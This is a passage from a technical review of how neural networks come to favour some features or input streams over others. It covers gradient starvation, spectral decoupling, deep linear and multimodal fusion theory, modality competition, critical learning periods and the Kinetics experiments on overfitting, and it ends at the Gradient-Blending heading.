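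$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength mixes predictiveness with availability, so the theory can't say which of the two is responsible.

Pezeshki and colleagues then follow the error signals of the examples, $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{m_i})$, instead of the weights. In an equivalent form of the training problem these obey

$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\,US^2U^{\top}\right)$$

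The logarithm acts on each example separately. Any coupling comes from the matrix $US^2U^{\top}$. With two examples and two features that overlap by a small amount $\delta$, its off-diagonal entry works out as

$$\delta\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,\left(s_1^2 - s_2^2\right)$$

This is zero when each example contains only one feature or when the features are equally strong, so starvation requires both overlap and unequal strength. For that case, they proved the inequality above using approximations that hold for small overlap.

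The theorem is narrower than the name suggests. It describes the solution at the end of training with weight decay, and it shows that the response to the weaker feature falls but doesn't show that it reaches zero. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the mechanism in a small experiment with an ordinary network, using two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different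 optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

Under the plain logistic loss, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so a network can keep improving by making more confident predictions from the feature it has already learned. With the penalty, the loss on an example is lowest at a finite margin $m$, where $1/(1+e^m) = \lambda m$. For $\lambda = 0.01$, that margin is about 3.4, and the error signal there is 0.034, five times its value at margin 5.

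The penalty also removes the coupling. In the equation for the error signals, $US^2U^{\top}$ cancels and leaves

$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Every example now follows the same equation independently, so all their margins approach the same value. A feature that fits some examples strongly and others weakly or wrongly can't achieve this alone, so training also favors learning other features. This suggests that the method should fail when one feature is perfectly predictive and equally strong in every example, since that feature could bring all the margins to the target alone.

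| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Hair colour, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary test | 92.8% | 92.9% |

In the coloured-digit task, a network decides whether a digit is below five. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A network trained without colour scored 73.0%, so spectral decoupling recovered most of the achievable accuracy. The networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4% on coloured pictures with the digit removed, so both had learned the colour rule. With spectral decoupling, the network's colour-based predictions were less confident, and the digit's shape could override them.

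The hair-colour task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy improved for the worst-performing group but fell by three points on average.

Both results depended on favourable tuning. For the digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings with access to the test condition, as they did for the rival methods, and they caution that this isn't possible in general. For hair colour, they used a variant with four settings, selected for the best worst-group accuracy, which required knowing which groups mattered. The method helped when the test conditions changed, but it made almost no difference on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, so these results give little reason to expect better accuracy when conditions stay the same.

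### Slow learning or no learning

A plain linear classifier still learns the weaker feature, although the term "starvation" suggests that this feature gets nothing. Suppose every example has $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$, and both weights start at zero. The two updates share the same error signal, so $w_2$ is always a tenth of $w_1$, however small that signal becomes. When $w_1$ reaches 5, $w_2$ is 0.5, and the second feature supplies about 1% of the margin. The classifier would still correctly label a test example that had only the second feature, with 51% confidence.

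Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can separate the data, the direction of a linear classifier's weights approaches the maximum-margin solution. This solution keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and in the example above it has the same ten-to-one ratio. Over $t$ steps the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the distance from the final direction typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$, which is extremely slow. A second feature that the final solution needs may therefore still have far too little weight when the training loss looks negligible.

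Training for longer doesn't always stop a model relying on a shortcut, because the maximum-margin solution can itself favour one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input gave the label perfectly. Another was ten times larger and matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right. On test data where the large input was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%.

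The maximum-margin rule favours small weights, and a large input needs only a small weight. The model can use that input to classify nine tenths of the examples, and there is enough noise in the other inputs to memorise the rest. Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of shortcut bias, probably because their data contained only the two features and no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorise examples.

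Puli and colleagues propose losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. They prove that, in their linear task with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the perfect feature. The spectral decoupling loss has the same shape, although Pezeshki and colleagues arrived at it differently.

Depth makes the bias stronger. In the simplest two-layer version of the linear example, each weight is the square of a trained parameter, $w_j = u_j^2$. By the chain rule, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so a feature that gets ahead also speeds up. If both weights start at 0.001, $w_2$ has reached only 0.0023 by the time $w_1$ reaches 5, compared with 0.5 without the extra layer.

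*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) analyses networks of this kind at any depth. With large starting weights, they behave at first like the plain linear classifier. If training continues indefinitely, they move towards sparse solutions, which use as few features as possible. In the example, the sparse limit drops the second feature altogether. But some of these limits appear only when the training loss is far below $10^{-100}$, much lower than any practical run reaches. At realistic losses, the networks' behaviour matched neither extreme. Theorems about infinite training therefore don't establish which features a real network will have learned, because that depends heavily on how much of each it had learned when the error signal faded and training stopped.

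Hermann and colleagues found that a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce a shortcut bias, and that adding layers increased it.

### Confirmation and revision since 2025

The choice of optimiser now looks more important than the early experiments suggested. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, the method most practitioners use, which adapts the step size for each weight. It reports that, on clusters of artificial points, gradient descent led a two-layer network to a straight boundary, while Adam led it to a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also generalised better on several datasets with misleading correlations. However, switching to Adam made no difference on the crescents. Adam rescales small gradients, which should in principle offset some of the starvation, but evidently it doesn't do so reliably.

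The basic mechanism, competition for a shared error, also occurs outside classification, so it isn't specific to the logistic loss. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rebuild another network's internal activity from a small number of active features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the features captured the average activity within about 100,000 steps. The remaining error then shrank, and the bias terms, which could have represented that average more directly, lost their consistent gradient and learned slowly.

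*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the same name for a different mechanism, in which syntactic features starve semantic ones because the loss curves more steeply along syntactic directions. This gives the syntactic features larger gradients from the start, before any feature has been learned. The difference in curvature explains which feature is learned faster at first, while the shrinking error signal explains why the others don't catch up.

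A more serious challenge is that the preference for simple rules may not come from gradients. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites experiments in which optimisers that don't use gradients also tend to find simple solutions. On this view, they find them because simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites related evidence that networks with random, untrained weights tend to compute simple functions. These findings show that a simplicity bias can arise without starvation, but starvation may still contribute, since spectral decoupling changed which features networks used by changing only the training objective.

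The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of errors it leaves. A crude shortcut is short to describe, but every further example it gets wrong lengthens the list, so with enough data a longer and more accurate rule gives a shorter total. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, more data doesn't displace it. More data can also make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere, and in those cases Marty and colleagues find that limiting the data helps.

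Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the stacked digits and photographs, using repeated rounds of a modified gradient descent to push networks towards features they had missed. Probes recovered much more information about the photographs from networks trained in late rounds than from those trained in early ones. On a broader test of image features, however, these networks combined did no better than an ensemble of ordinary networks with different random starts.

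## Why one input is learned first and another late or never

When a network with a separate encoder for each stream learns slowly, it often learns from one stream, makes almost no progress for a while, and only then starts to learn from the other. Zhang and colleagues worked out how long this unimodal phase lasts in deep linear networks, which have several layers of trained weights but no activation functions. These networks can represent only the functions that linear regression can, but they train differently because each input's overall weight is a product of several weights that all change during training.

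### Plateaus in late fusion

Suppose each stream is a single number and passes through a single hidden unit. A two-layer network with late fusion then computes

$$\hat y = a_2a_1x_A + b_2b_1x_B$$

Gradient descent on the mean squared error changes stream B's weights at the rates

$$\dot b_1 \propto b_2\,e_B \qquad\qquad \dot b_2 \propto b_1\,e_B \qquad\qquad e_B = \langle (y-\hat y)\,x_B\rangle$$

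The angle brackets mean an average over the training set, so $e_B$ measures how strongly the remaining error varies with stream B. Each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so if both weights are zero, neither can change, however large $e_B$ is.

The network therefore has a point where it fits the target as well as stream A allows, stream B's weights are zero, and every gradient vanishes. This is a saddle point, because the loss would still fall if B's weights moved away from zero together. A second saddle exists with the streams swapped. Training passes close to one of the saddles but doesn't land exactly on it, because the weights start small rather than at zero. Near the first saddle, B's weights take a long time to grow, so the training loss plateaus, and an engineer could mistake the plateau for the end of training.

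With early fusion, both streams feed the same hidden unit, and the network computes $\hat y = c\,(w_Ax_A + w_Bx_B)$. Stream B's weight changes at a rate proportional to $c\,e_B$. Fitting stream A requires a nonzero $c$, which gives B a gradient too. Zhang and colleagues show that, with any number of hidden units, all the gradients vanish together only where the output is zero for all inputs or where both streams are fully fitted. Their early-fusion networks learned the two streams almost simultaneously.

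### How long the phase lasts

For two-layer late fusion, with any number of inputs per stream, the ratio of the two learning times is

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert - \lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert}{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B} - \Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_{AB}\rVert}$$

A is the stream that the network learns first. The times $t_A$ and $t_B$ are when each stream's overall weight gets halfway to its plateau. All inputs have mean zero, so the other symbols are covariances:

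- $\Sigma_{yx_A} = \langle y\,x_A^\top\rangle$ is the covariance of the target with stream A, and $\Sigma_{yx_B}$ is the same for stream B.
- $\Sigma_A = \langle x_Ax_A^\top\rangle$ is the covariance of stream A's inputs with each other.
- $\Sigma_{AB} = \langle x_Ax_B^\top\rangle$ is the covariance between the streams.
- The double bars give the length of a vector.

The formula comes from following the weights while they are small. At first, a stream's weights grow exponentially at a rate set by the stream's covariance with the target. Once the network has learned A, A already accounts for part of what B could have explained, so B's growth rate drops to the denominator of the formula, an effect that resembles gradient starvation.

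Zhang and colleagues' standard example is the target $y = x_A + x_B$, where the inputs are single numbers with standard deviations 2 and 1 and correlation $\rho$. A's growth rate is $4+2\rho$. B's growth rate is $1+2\rho$ until A is learned and $1-\rho^2$ afterwards, so B takes $1 + 3/(1-\rho^2)$ times as long to learn as A.

| Correlation | A's growth rate | B's rate, before and after A is learned | Time ratio | Variance of the target that A leaves unexplained |
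|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1, then 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2, then 0.75 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8, then 0.19 | 16.8 | 2% |

In the middle row, for example, both streams' weights have the same distance to grow on a logarithmic scale. A covers it in 1/5 of a time unit, and by then B has covered 2/5 of it. At a rate of 0.75, the remaining 3/5 takes B another 4/5 of a unit. B takes one unit in total, five times as long as A. Starting with smaller weights lengthens both times by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

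At a correlation of 0.9, the network takes a long time to learn B, but A leaves only 2% of the variance for B to explain (last column). Until the network learns B, A's weight includes part of B's contribution, so it rises to 1.45 before falling back to the correct value of 1.

If B is an exact copy of A at half the size, the correlation is 1 and the denominator is zero. By fitting A, the network has removed the whole error, so B's weights have no reason to grow and the ratio is infinite. This is the two-copies case again. (The copies have to differ in size. If they are equally large, the numerator is zero as well, and the formula gives no answer.)

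Simulations of linear networks agreed closely with the formula, as did simulations of two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, as long as the target was linear. Replacing the squared error with the logistic loss didn't change the ratio, because the two losses give the same gradients up to a constant factor while the outputs are close to zero.

### Learned first does not mean more useful

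The network first learns the input with the larger covariance with the target, and covariance depends on the units of measurement. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the target is $y = x_A + 4x_B$, with uncorrelated inputs whose variances are 9 and 1. The covariances with the target are 9 for A and 4 for B, so the network learns A first. But A explains only 9 of the target's 25 units of variance, while B explains 16. The loss therefore plateaus at 64% of its starting value, whereas learning B first would have brought it down to 36%.

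Dividing A by 3 would give both inputs a variance of 1 and turn the target into $3x_A' + 4x_B$. The inputs' covariances with the target would then be 3 and 4, so the network would learn B first, although the data contain the same information. Hermann and colleagues' availability experiments relied on the same effect of scale. Rescaling raw inputs is easy, but in a deep network the encoders also change the scale of their features as they train.

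How fast a network learns an input may also depend on how much processing that input needs. *SiMO* (2026) trained a system to detect objects from cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The jointly trained system did worse than a model that used LiDAR alone. *SiMO* attributes this to a difference in learning speed. LiDAR points give 3D positions almost directly, while the camera encoder has to infer them from flat images, so the LiDAR branch learns faster and dominates training. This is plausible, but LiDAR is also more informative for this task, and the comparison can't show whether it dominates because it is learned faster or because it is more useful.

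### How overfitting makes the delay permanent

A linear network always learns the second stream eventually if that stream would improve its predictions, so the theory needs another factor to explain why some networks never learn it. Zhang and colleagues found one by reducing the amount of training data. They gave each stream 50 inputs, added noise to the target, and trained on either 700 or 70 examples.

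With 700 examples, test error followed training error. Early and late fusion both ended up better than the best unimodal model, and the unimodal phase only made training take longer.

With 70 examples, the network had more inputs than examples and could fit noise. The early-fusion network learned both streams at the same time. Its test error then began to rise, but stopping at the lowest point gave a model that used both streams and beat the unimodal one. The late-fusion network learned the faster stream and then started to fit that stream's noise, so test error rose while the training loss was still on its plateau. Stopping at the lowest test error would give a model that had learned nothing from the slower stream. Training until the network had learned both streams would overfit the faster one, and the test error might then be worse than a unimodal model could reach.

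Early stopping, a routine safeguard, makes a temporary bias permanent here. Gradient-Blending, a loss-weighting method, is based on the related observation that streams overfit at different rates.

### Where the streams join

The phase gets shorter if the streams join earlier. In a network with $L$ layers whose streams join at layer $L_f > 2$, the amount by which the time ratio exceeds 1 contains the factor $u_0^{\,L-L_f}$, where $u_0$ is the size of the starting weights and is well below 1. Each layer after the fusion point multiplies this excess by another $u_0$. These shared layers have already grown by the time the network has learned A, so only B's own layers still have to grow. With late fusion, the exponent is zero and the ratio is the same as in a two-layer network, however deep the network is.

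Zhang and colleagues checked the trend on a less artificial task. The network received two pictures of handwritten digits, and noise corrupted the second picture in 60% of examples, the first in 20% and neither in 20%. They recorded when the network reached 50% accuracy on each picture with the other replaced by a blank. The ratios are averages over five runs.

| Layer where the streams join | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
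|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The fully connected networks had five layers, so their last row shows late fusion. The convolutional networks had one more layer after the last fusion point tested. Blanking an input can distort accuracy, but the distortion would have to grow with fusion depth to explain a trend this steep. A more serious limitation is that both streams are pictures of digits. The same early features work for both, so the benefits of early fusion appear in this task but its drawbacks don't.

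In another of their tasks, the target is $x_A + \mathrm{XOR}(x_B)$, where $x_A$ is a number and $x_B$ is a pair of bits within one stream. Two-layer late-fusion ReLU networks solved it every time. Early-fusion networks had trouble learning it, and when $x_A$ varied a lot, they could get stuck using $x_A$ alone. Their shared hidden units turned towards the direction most correlated with the target, which was the easy linear one, so the networks didn't form the units that XOR needs. The late-fusion networks also had twice as many hidden units, 100 for each stream. So early fusion can itself cause a network to ignore a stream. Zhang and colleagues suspect a trade-off where early fusion helps a network use its streams together and late fusion helps each encoder learn features that suit its own data.

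### Modality competition

In the linear theory, the data determine which stream is learned first. In the network that Huang and colleagues analysed in their 2022 work on modality competition, chance also affects which stream is learned, and the losing stream stays unlearned.

Their data have $K$ classes, and each class has one characteristic pattern in each stream. Stream $r$ is generated as

$$X^r = M^rz^r + \xi^r$$

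The columns of $M^r$ are the patterns, which are at right angles to each other. The vector $z^r$ gives the strength of each pattern in this example, and $\xi^r$ is noise. Most entries of $z^r$ are zero, so this is called a sparse coding model. Usually the true class's pattern is the strongest, and the stream is sufficient to identify the class. With a small probability $\mu_r$, that pattern is weaker than stray patterns from other classes, and the stream is insufficient. For example, a shop's photograph of a plain cardboard box is insufficient to identify what is inside.

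The network uses late fusion. Each encoder is a single layer of neurons, and the class scores are sums of the neurons' outputs, with the output weights fixed at 1. The activation function is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, proportional to $x^q$ for small positive inputs, with $q$ at least 3, and linear for large inputs.

Let $\Gamma$ be the strongest match between one class's pattern in one stream and any of the neurons responsible for that class. Early in training it grows as

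$$\Gamma^{(t+1)} \approx \Gamma^{(t)} + \eta A\,\bigl(\Gamma^{(t)}\bigr)^{q-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the data. Because the exponent $q-1$ is at least 2, a stream that is slightly ahead pulls away. Suppose $q = 3$, $A$ is the same for both streams, and the two matches start at 0.0010 and 0.0011 by chance. With small steps, when the leader reaches 1 the other has reached only 0.011. A lead of 10% has become a lead of about 90 to 1. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 10%.

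Huang and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the leading stream's match grows until its neurons reach the linear part of the activation function. In the second, the loss falls quickly as the network becomes confident based on that stream. The other stream's match stays near its random starting level until training has almost converged.

A stream with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but even a much weaker one has some chance, which shrinks only as a power of the number of neurons per class. The streams compete separately for each class. A network might learn to recognise dogs from the soundtrack and guitars from the frames, so that each encoder learns useful features for only some of the classes.

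Their main theorem follows from this. Let $p_r$ be the average probability that stream $r$ wins a class. The joint network reaches zero training error, and its test error is approximately

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_1+p_2\approx 1$$

A unimodal model of stream $r$ has a test error of about $\mu_r$, since it fails on the examples where its stream is insufficient. The joint error is therefore a weighted average of the unimodal errors and can't be lower than the smaller one. With unimodal errors of 4% and 10%, and a 70% chance that the joint network learns the better stream for a given class, it would get 5.8% of examples wrong. A network that had learned both streams for every class could use the other stream whenever one was insufficient. If the failures were independent, both streams would be insufficient in only 0.4% of examples.

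In a companion result, Huang and colleagues show that an encoder taken from the joint network and used alone has a real chance of a test error of at least $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. They call this almost random guessing, which overstates the result. Random guessing gives an error of $1-1/K$, so with 100 classes the lower bound is 1%, while guessing gives an error of 99%.

### Products with a photograph and a title

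Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify products from a photograph and a short title, using about 600,000 products for training and 10,000 for validation. Each input had its own small six-layer transformer, trained from scratch. The joint network added the two transformers' outputs and passed the sum to a linear classifier.

The best unimodal model beat the joint one. When the jointly trained encoders were frozen and a new classifier was fitted to each, both did worse than encoders trained alone. The drop in accuracy varied by class. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero, although an image model trained alone had recognised some of those products. Both findings are consistent with the inputs competing separately within each class.

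The experiment doesn't test the role of chance, the most distinctive part of the theory. That would require training the same network from several random starts and checking whether the same inputs win each time. Wu and colleagues' repeated runs give some indirect evidence. Chance apparently determined which identical copy of an input won, but with colour and depth video, differences in the data seemed to matter more than chance.

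The theorem also underestimates joint training on some real data. It implies that joint training never beats the better unimodal model, but Peng and colleagues' joint model did so on VGGSound, even though its encoders were weaker than those trained alone. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) likewise reports that joint training leaves every encoder, including the dominant one, less well trained than its unimodal counterpart, and attributes this to interference between the encoders and the fusion module.

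Some of the evidence that joint training harms the stronger stream is harder to interpret. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) studied fusion by cross-attention, in which each stream's features are recomputed using the other's. The stronger stream's accuracy on its own fell by an average of 11.6 points across seven settings. But the classifier had been trained on both streams together, so part of the drop may come from giving it only one stream.

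### Why one theory predicts "late" and the other "never"

Much of the disagreement over whether chance decides which input is learned first comes down to how small weights grow. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) compare two kinds of two-layer network. If a hidden unit's output is linear in its own weights, small weights grow exponentially and the data determine the order of learning. If the output is quadratic in those weights, they grow faster than exponentially, and whichever unit started largest gets far ahead of the others. The researchers conjecture that higher powers behave like the quadratic case. The smoothed ReLU in the competition proof is one of these higher powers.

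Simulations supported the distinction. Making all directions in the data equally strong removed the plateaus between learning stages in linear networks, but only shortened them in a simplified quadratic attention model. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but hardly affected those in the linear networks.

The weights of a late-fusion linear network with three or more layers also grow faster than exponentially, so luck in their starting values could matter there too. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both branches start with weights of equal overall size, which is reasonable for wide layers because random differences average out. Huang and colleagues instead follow the single best-matching neuron, for which random differences don't average out.

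Whether the network ever learns the losing stream depends more on what error is left for that stream to reduce. In the linear example, stream A alone can't fit the target, so B's weights grow until they reduce the error that A can't. In the competition model, either stream is enough to classify almost every training example. Once the network has learned a class from one stream, the cross-entropy error on the examples for which that stream is enough nearly vanishes. The network can fit the few remaining examples through their individual noise, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did when they memorised exceptions. The competition model is therefore close to the linear theory's case of duplicate streams, for which the time ratio is infinite.

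So the theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The more the streams overlap on the training data, the longer a network takes to learn the second one, and with enough overlap it may never do so. In both theories the streams compete to reduce the same error, but *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) proposes a cause that doesn't require this competition. It argues that neurons in the fusion layers mix useful features from one stream with noise from another, so the network can't use the features without the noise, which makes them less useful. On this account, adding streams makes such mixing more likely.

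### Critical learning periods

A delay can also do lasting damage if the network can't undo what it learned in the meantime. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, tested this by disturbing one input early in training and then restoring it. The term "critical learning period" comes from biology, where an animal with blurred vision in one eye when young may never learn to use that eye properly, even after treatment.

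They cut small photographs into left and right halves and fed each half to its own branch of a network, so that the two streams were equally informative. For the first part of training they blurred the right half. They then trained for 180 more epochs (passes through the data) on sharp pictures. To see what the network had learned, they measured for each unit in its last hidden layer

$$\mathrm{RSV} = \frac{V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}}}{V_{\text{left}} + V_{\text{right}}}$$

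where $V_{\text{left}}$ is how much the unit's activity varies when the left input changes and the right one stays fixed, and $V_{\text{right}}$ is the reverse. The value is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. After normal training, most units were near 0. After a long enough early blur, nearly all of them responded only to the half that had always been sharp. Accuracy suffered permanently too, though less severely, because one half of a picture is often enough. Deeper networks suffered more.

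In a second experiment both halves were sharp, but for a while they came from different pictures, and the network had to name one of the two, chosen at random. Afterwards almost every unit responded to only one side, so the network could learn little that depended on combining the two. Accuracy fell further in a task that needs such combinations. A transformer had to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a video, where motion is visible only in the difference between the frames. Early training on mismatched frames lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%.

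Removing one input could stop a deep linear network from learning another for a while, because the hidden layer had linked the two, but the network eventually reached the best solution. The nonlinear networks didn't recover. A linear theory may therefore describe the start of the unimodal phase well but overestimate how well the network recovers from it. Kleinman and colleagues imposed their disturbances from outside, so their experiments show that early neglect can become permanent, but not that an ordinary unimodal phase is severe enough to cause this.

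Early mismatches did little harm to the video transformer when it first learned to fill in hidden patches of both frames, using one frame to reconstruct the other, and only then learned to name actions. Kleinman and colleagues warn that encoders pretrained separately may never learn to combine their streams. Their evidence is indirect, because their mismatched pairs actively taught the network to treat the two streams as unrelated.

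### How far the theories reach

Both theories assume plain gradient descent, which few large models use. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each update to be equally strong in every direction. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest direction first and passes near a saddle point before learning each new direction. A simplified version of Muon avoids the saddle points and learns all directions at the same speed, finishing the weakest first. The time-ratio formula would not hold for such an optimiser.

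Learning everything at once can keep a network from finding a rule that its inputs share. In one of their tests, a linear network had seven sources of input and seven outputs connected through one shared layer, but it was trained on only some of the pairings. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learned the common rule and applied it to the pairings left out of training. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the rest. An optimiser that removed the unimodal phase could therefore make it harder for a network to learn what its streams have in common.

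In the linear theory, learning one stream reduces the error that drives learning of the other. *RollingQ* (2025) also finds a feedback loop in networks that combine streams by attention, which gives each stream a weight that depends on the example. As the favoured stream gets more attention, its encoder receives larger gradients and improves further, so the stream gets still more attention. On two video-and-sound datasets, the weaker stream's gradient never exceeded the stronger one's.

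Where training starts matters most for current models. Saddles matter when the weights start close to zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* extends part of the analysis to deep nonlinear networks, but again with small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that networks with large random weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle, and they leave open how deep transformers add complexity as they learn. A vision-language model usually starts from an already trained language model and image encoder, which is far from the starting point either theory assumes.

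Pretraining can determine which inputs a network learns during joint training. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the sparse coding model by first training each encoder alone. This lets the engineer choose the state from which joint training begins, and in the model, a suitable choice prevents modality competition.

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, show how much the order of training can matter in small transformers. Their models had to label a new item by finding a matching example earlier in the input. A model pretrained on one stream with 8,192 classes needed only 256 classes in a second stream to do this with both, because it could connect the new stream to a mechanism it already had. When they trained models on both streams from scratch, the asymmetry reversed, and performance depended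 more on the variety in the second stream, whose items came directly before the labels. They found a similar mechanism in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, and most of it came from the language model it was built on. These results suggest that in pretrained models the training history can outweigh the covariances and random starting weights on which the two theories depend, although they don't measure whether a large model neglects its images.

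## Why adding an input can lower accuracy

On Kinetics, networks trained jointly on frames and soundtracks did worse than networks trained on the frames alone. Ignoring the soundtrack would not by itself explain the drop, because a network that still learned fully from the frames would do about as well as one trained only on them. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to overfitting.

### The Kinetics experiments

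Kinetics has about 260,000 videos of 400 kinds of human action. Wang and colleagues trained on 240,000 of them and tested on 20,000. The three inputs were the colour frames, the soundtrack and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Each input had its own 50-layer encoder. The joint networks used late fusion, joining the encoders' features and passing them through two more layers to make a prediction.

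| Streams | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Optical flow | 75.1% | 62.1% |
| Sound | 85.9% | 19.7% |
| Frames and sound | 95.6% | 71.4% |
| Frames and optical flow | 91.9% | 71.3% |
| Optical flow and sound | 83.2% | 58.3% |
| All three | 96.5% | 70.0% |

In all four combinations, the joint network fitted the training videos better than its best single stream but did worse on new videos. Adding sound to the frames raised training accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1.2 points.

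The drop in accuracy was small but consistent. It was larger with two other optimisers, 2.9 points with Adam and 3.7 with AdaGrad. On a collection of sports videos, adding sound lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 60.2%.

### What the standard fixes achieved

The network that takes both frames and sound has nearly twice as many parameters as the one that takes frames alone, so it might be too large for the data. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the usual remedies for overfitting, along with other ways of combining the two inputs.

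Two changes recovered the accuracy that joint training had lost. Dropout, which randomly sets some features to zero during training, brought accuracy to 72.9%. Joining the streams midway through the encoders, which uses 37% fewer parameters than late fusion, brought it to 72.8%. These results are only 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than with the frames alone.

The other changes left the joint network below 72.6%. Training each encoder alone first and then fine-tuning the whole network gave 71.7%. Two kinds of gate, which let one stream adjust the other's features, also stayed below 72.6%. For early stopping, Wang and colleagues cut the number of training steps to 25%, 50% or 75% of the full schedule. This reduced overfitting, but the network learned too little from the frames, and even the best of these did worse than full training.

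They also gave each stream its own classifier and loss, in addition to the joint one. With equal weights on the losses, accuracy fell to 70.8%. When the loss weights were learned during training, accuracy was about the same as with plain joint training, because more weight went to the joint classifier, which had the lowest training loss.

### Streams that overfit at different rates

The sound network got 85.9% of the training videos right but only 19.7% of the new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training videos. The gap was 17 points for the frames and 13 for optical flow. Wang and colleagues concluded that joint networks do worse partly because they have more capacity to overfit, and partly because their streams overfit at different rates. If training lasts long enough for the network to learn the frames, it also has time to memorise the soundtracks, and stopping early enough to prevent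 this means stopping before it has learned the frames. A similar trade-off arose in the late-fusion linear networks when they overfitted during the unimodal phase.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues define the overfitting at epoch $N$ as the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data, $O_N = L^*_N - L^{\text{train}}_N$. They estimate $L^*$ on held-out videos. The overfitting-to-generalization ratio (OGR) between two checkpoints $n$ epochs apart is

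$$\mathrm{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right| = \left|\frac{O_{N+n}-O_N}{L^*_N-L^*_{N+n}}\right|$$

The ratio is the growth of the gap between training loss and held-out loss, divided by the improvement in held-out loss. Suppose the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while the held-out loss falls from 2.2 to 1.7. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and the held-out loss improves by 0.5, so the ratio is 1, which means that half of the improvement on the training data didn't carry over to new data.

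A network that has barely started learning has hardly any gap, so a low ratio isn't enough to show that a network is good. Minimising the ratio over a whole training run would also take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues instead minimise its square for one small training step at a time.

### Gradient-Blending

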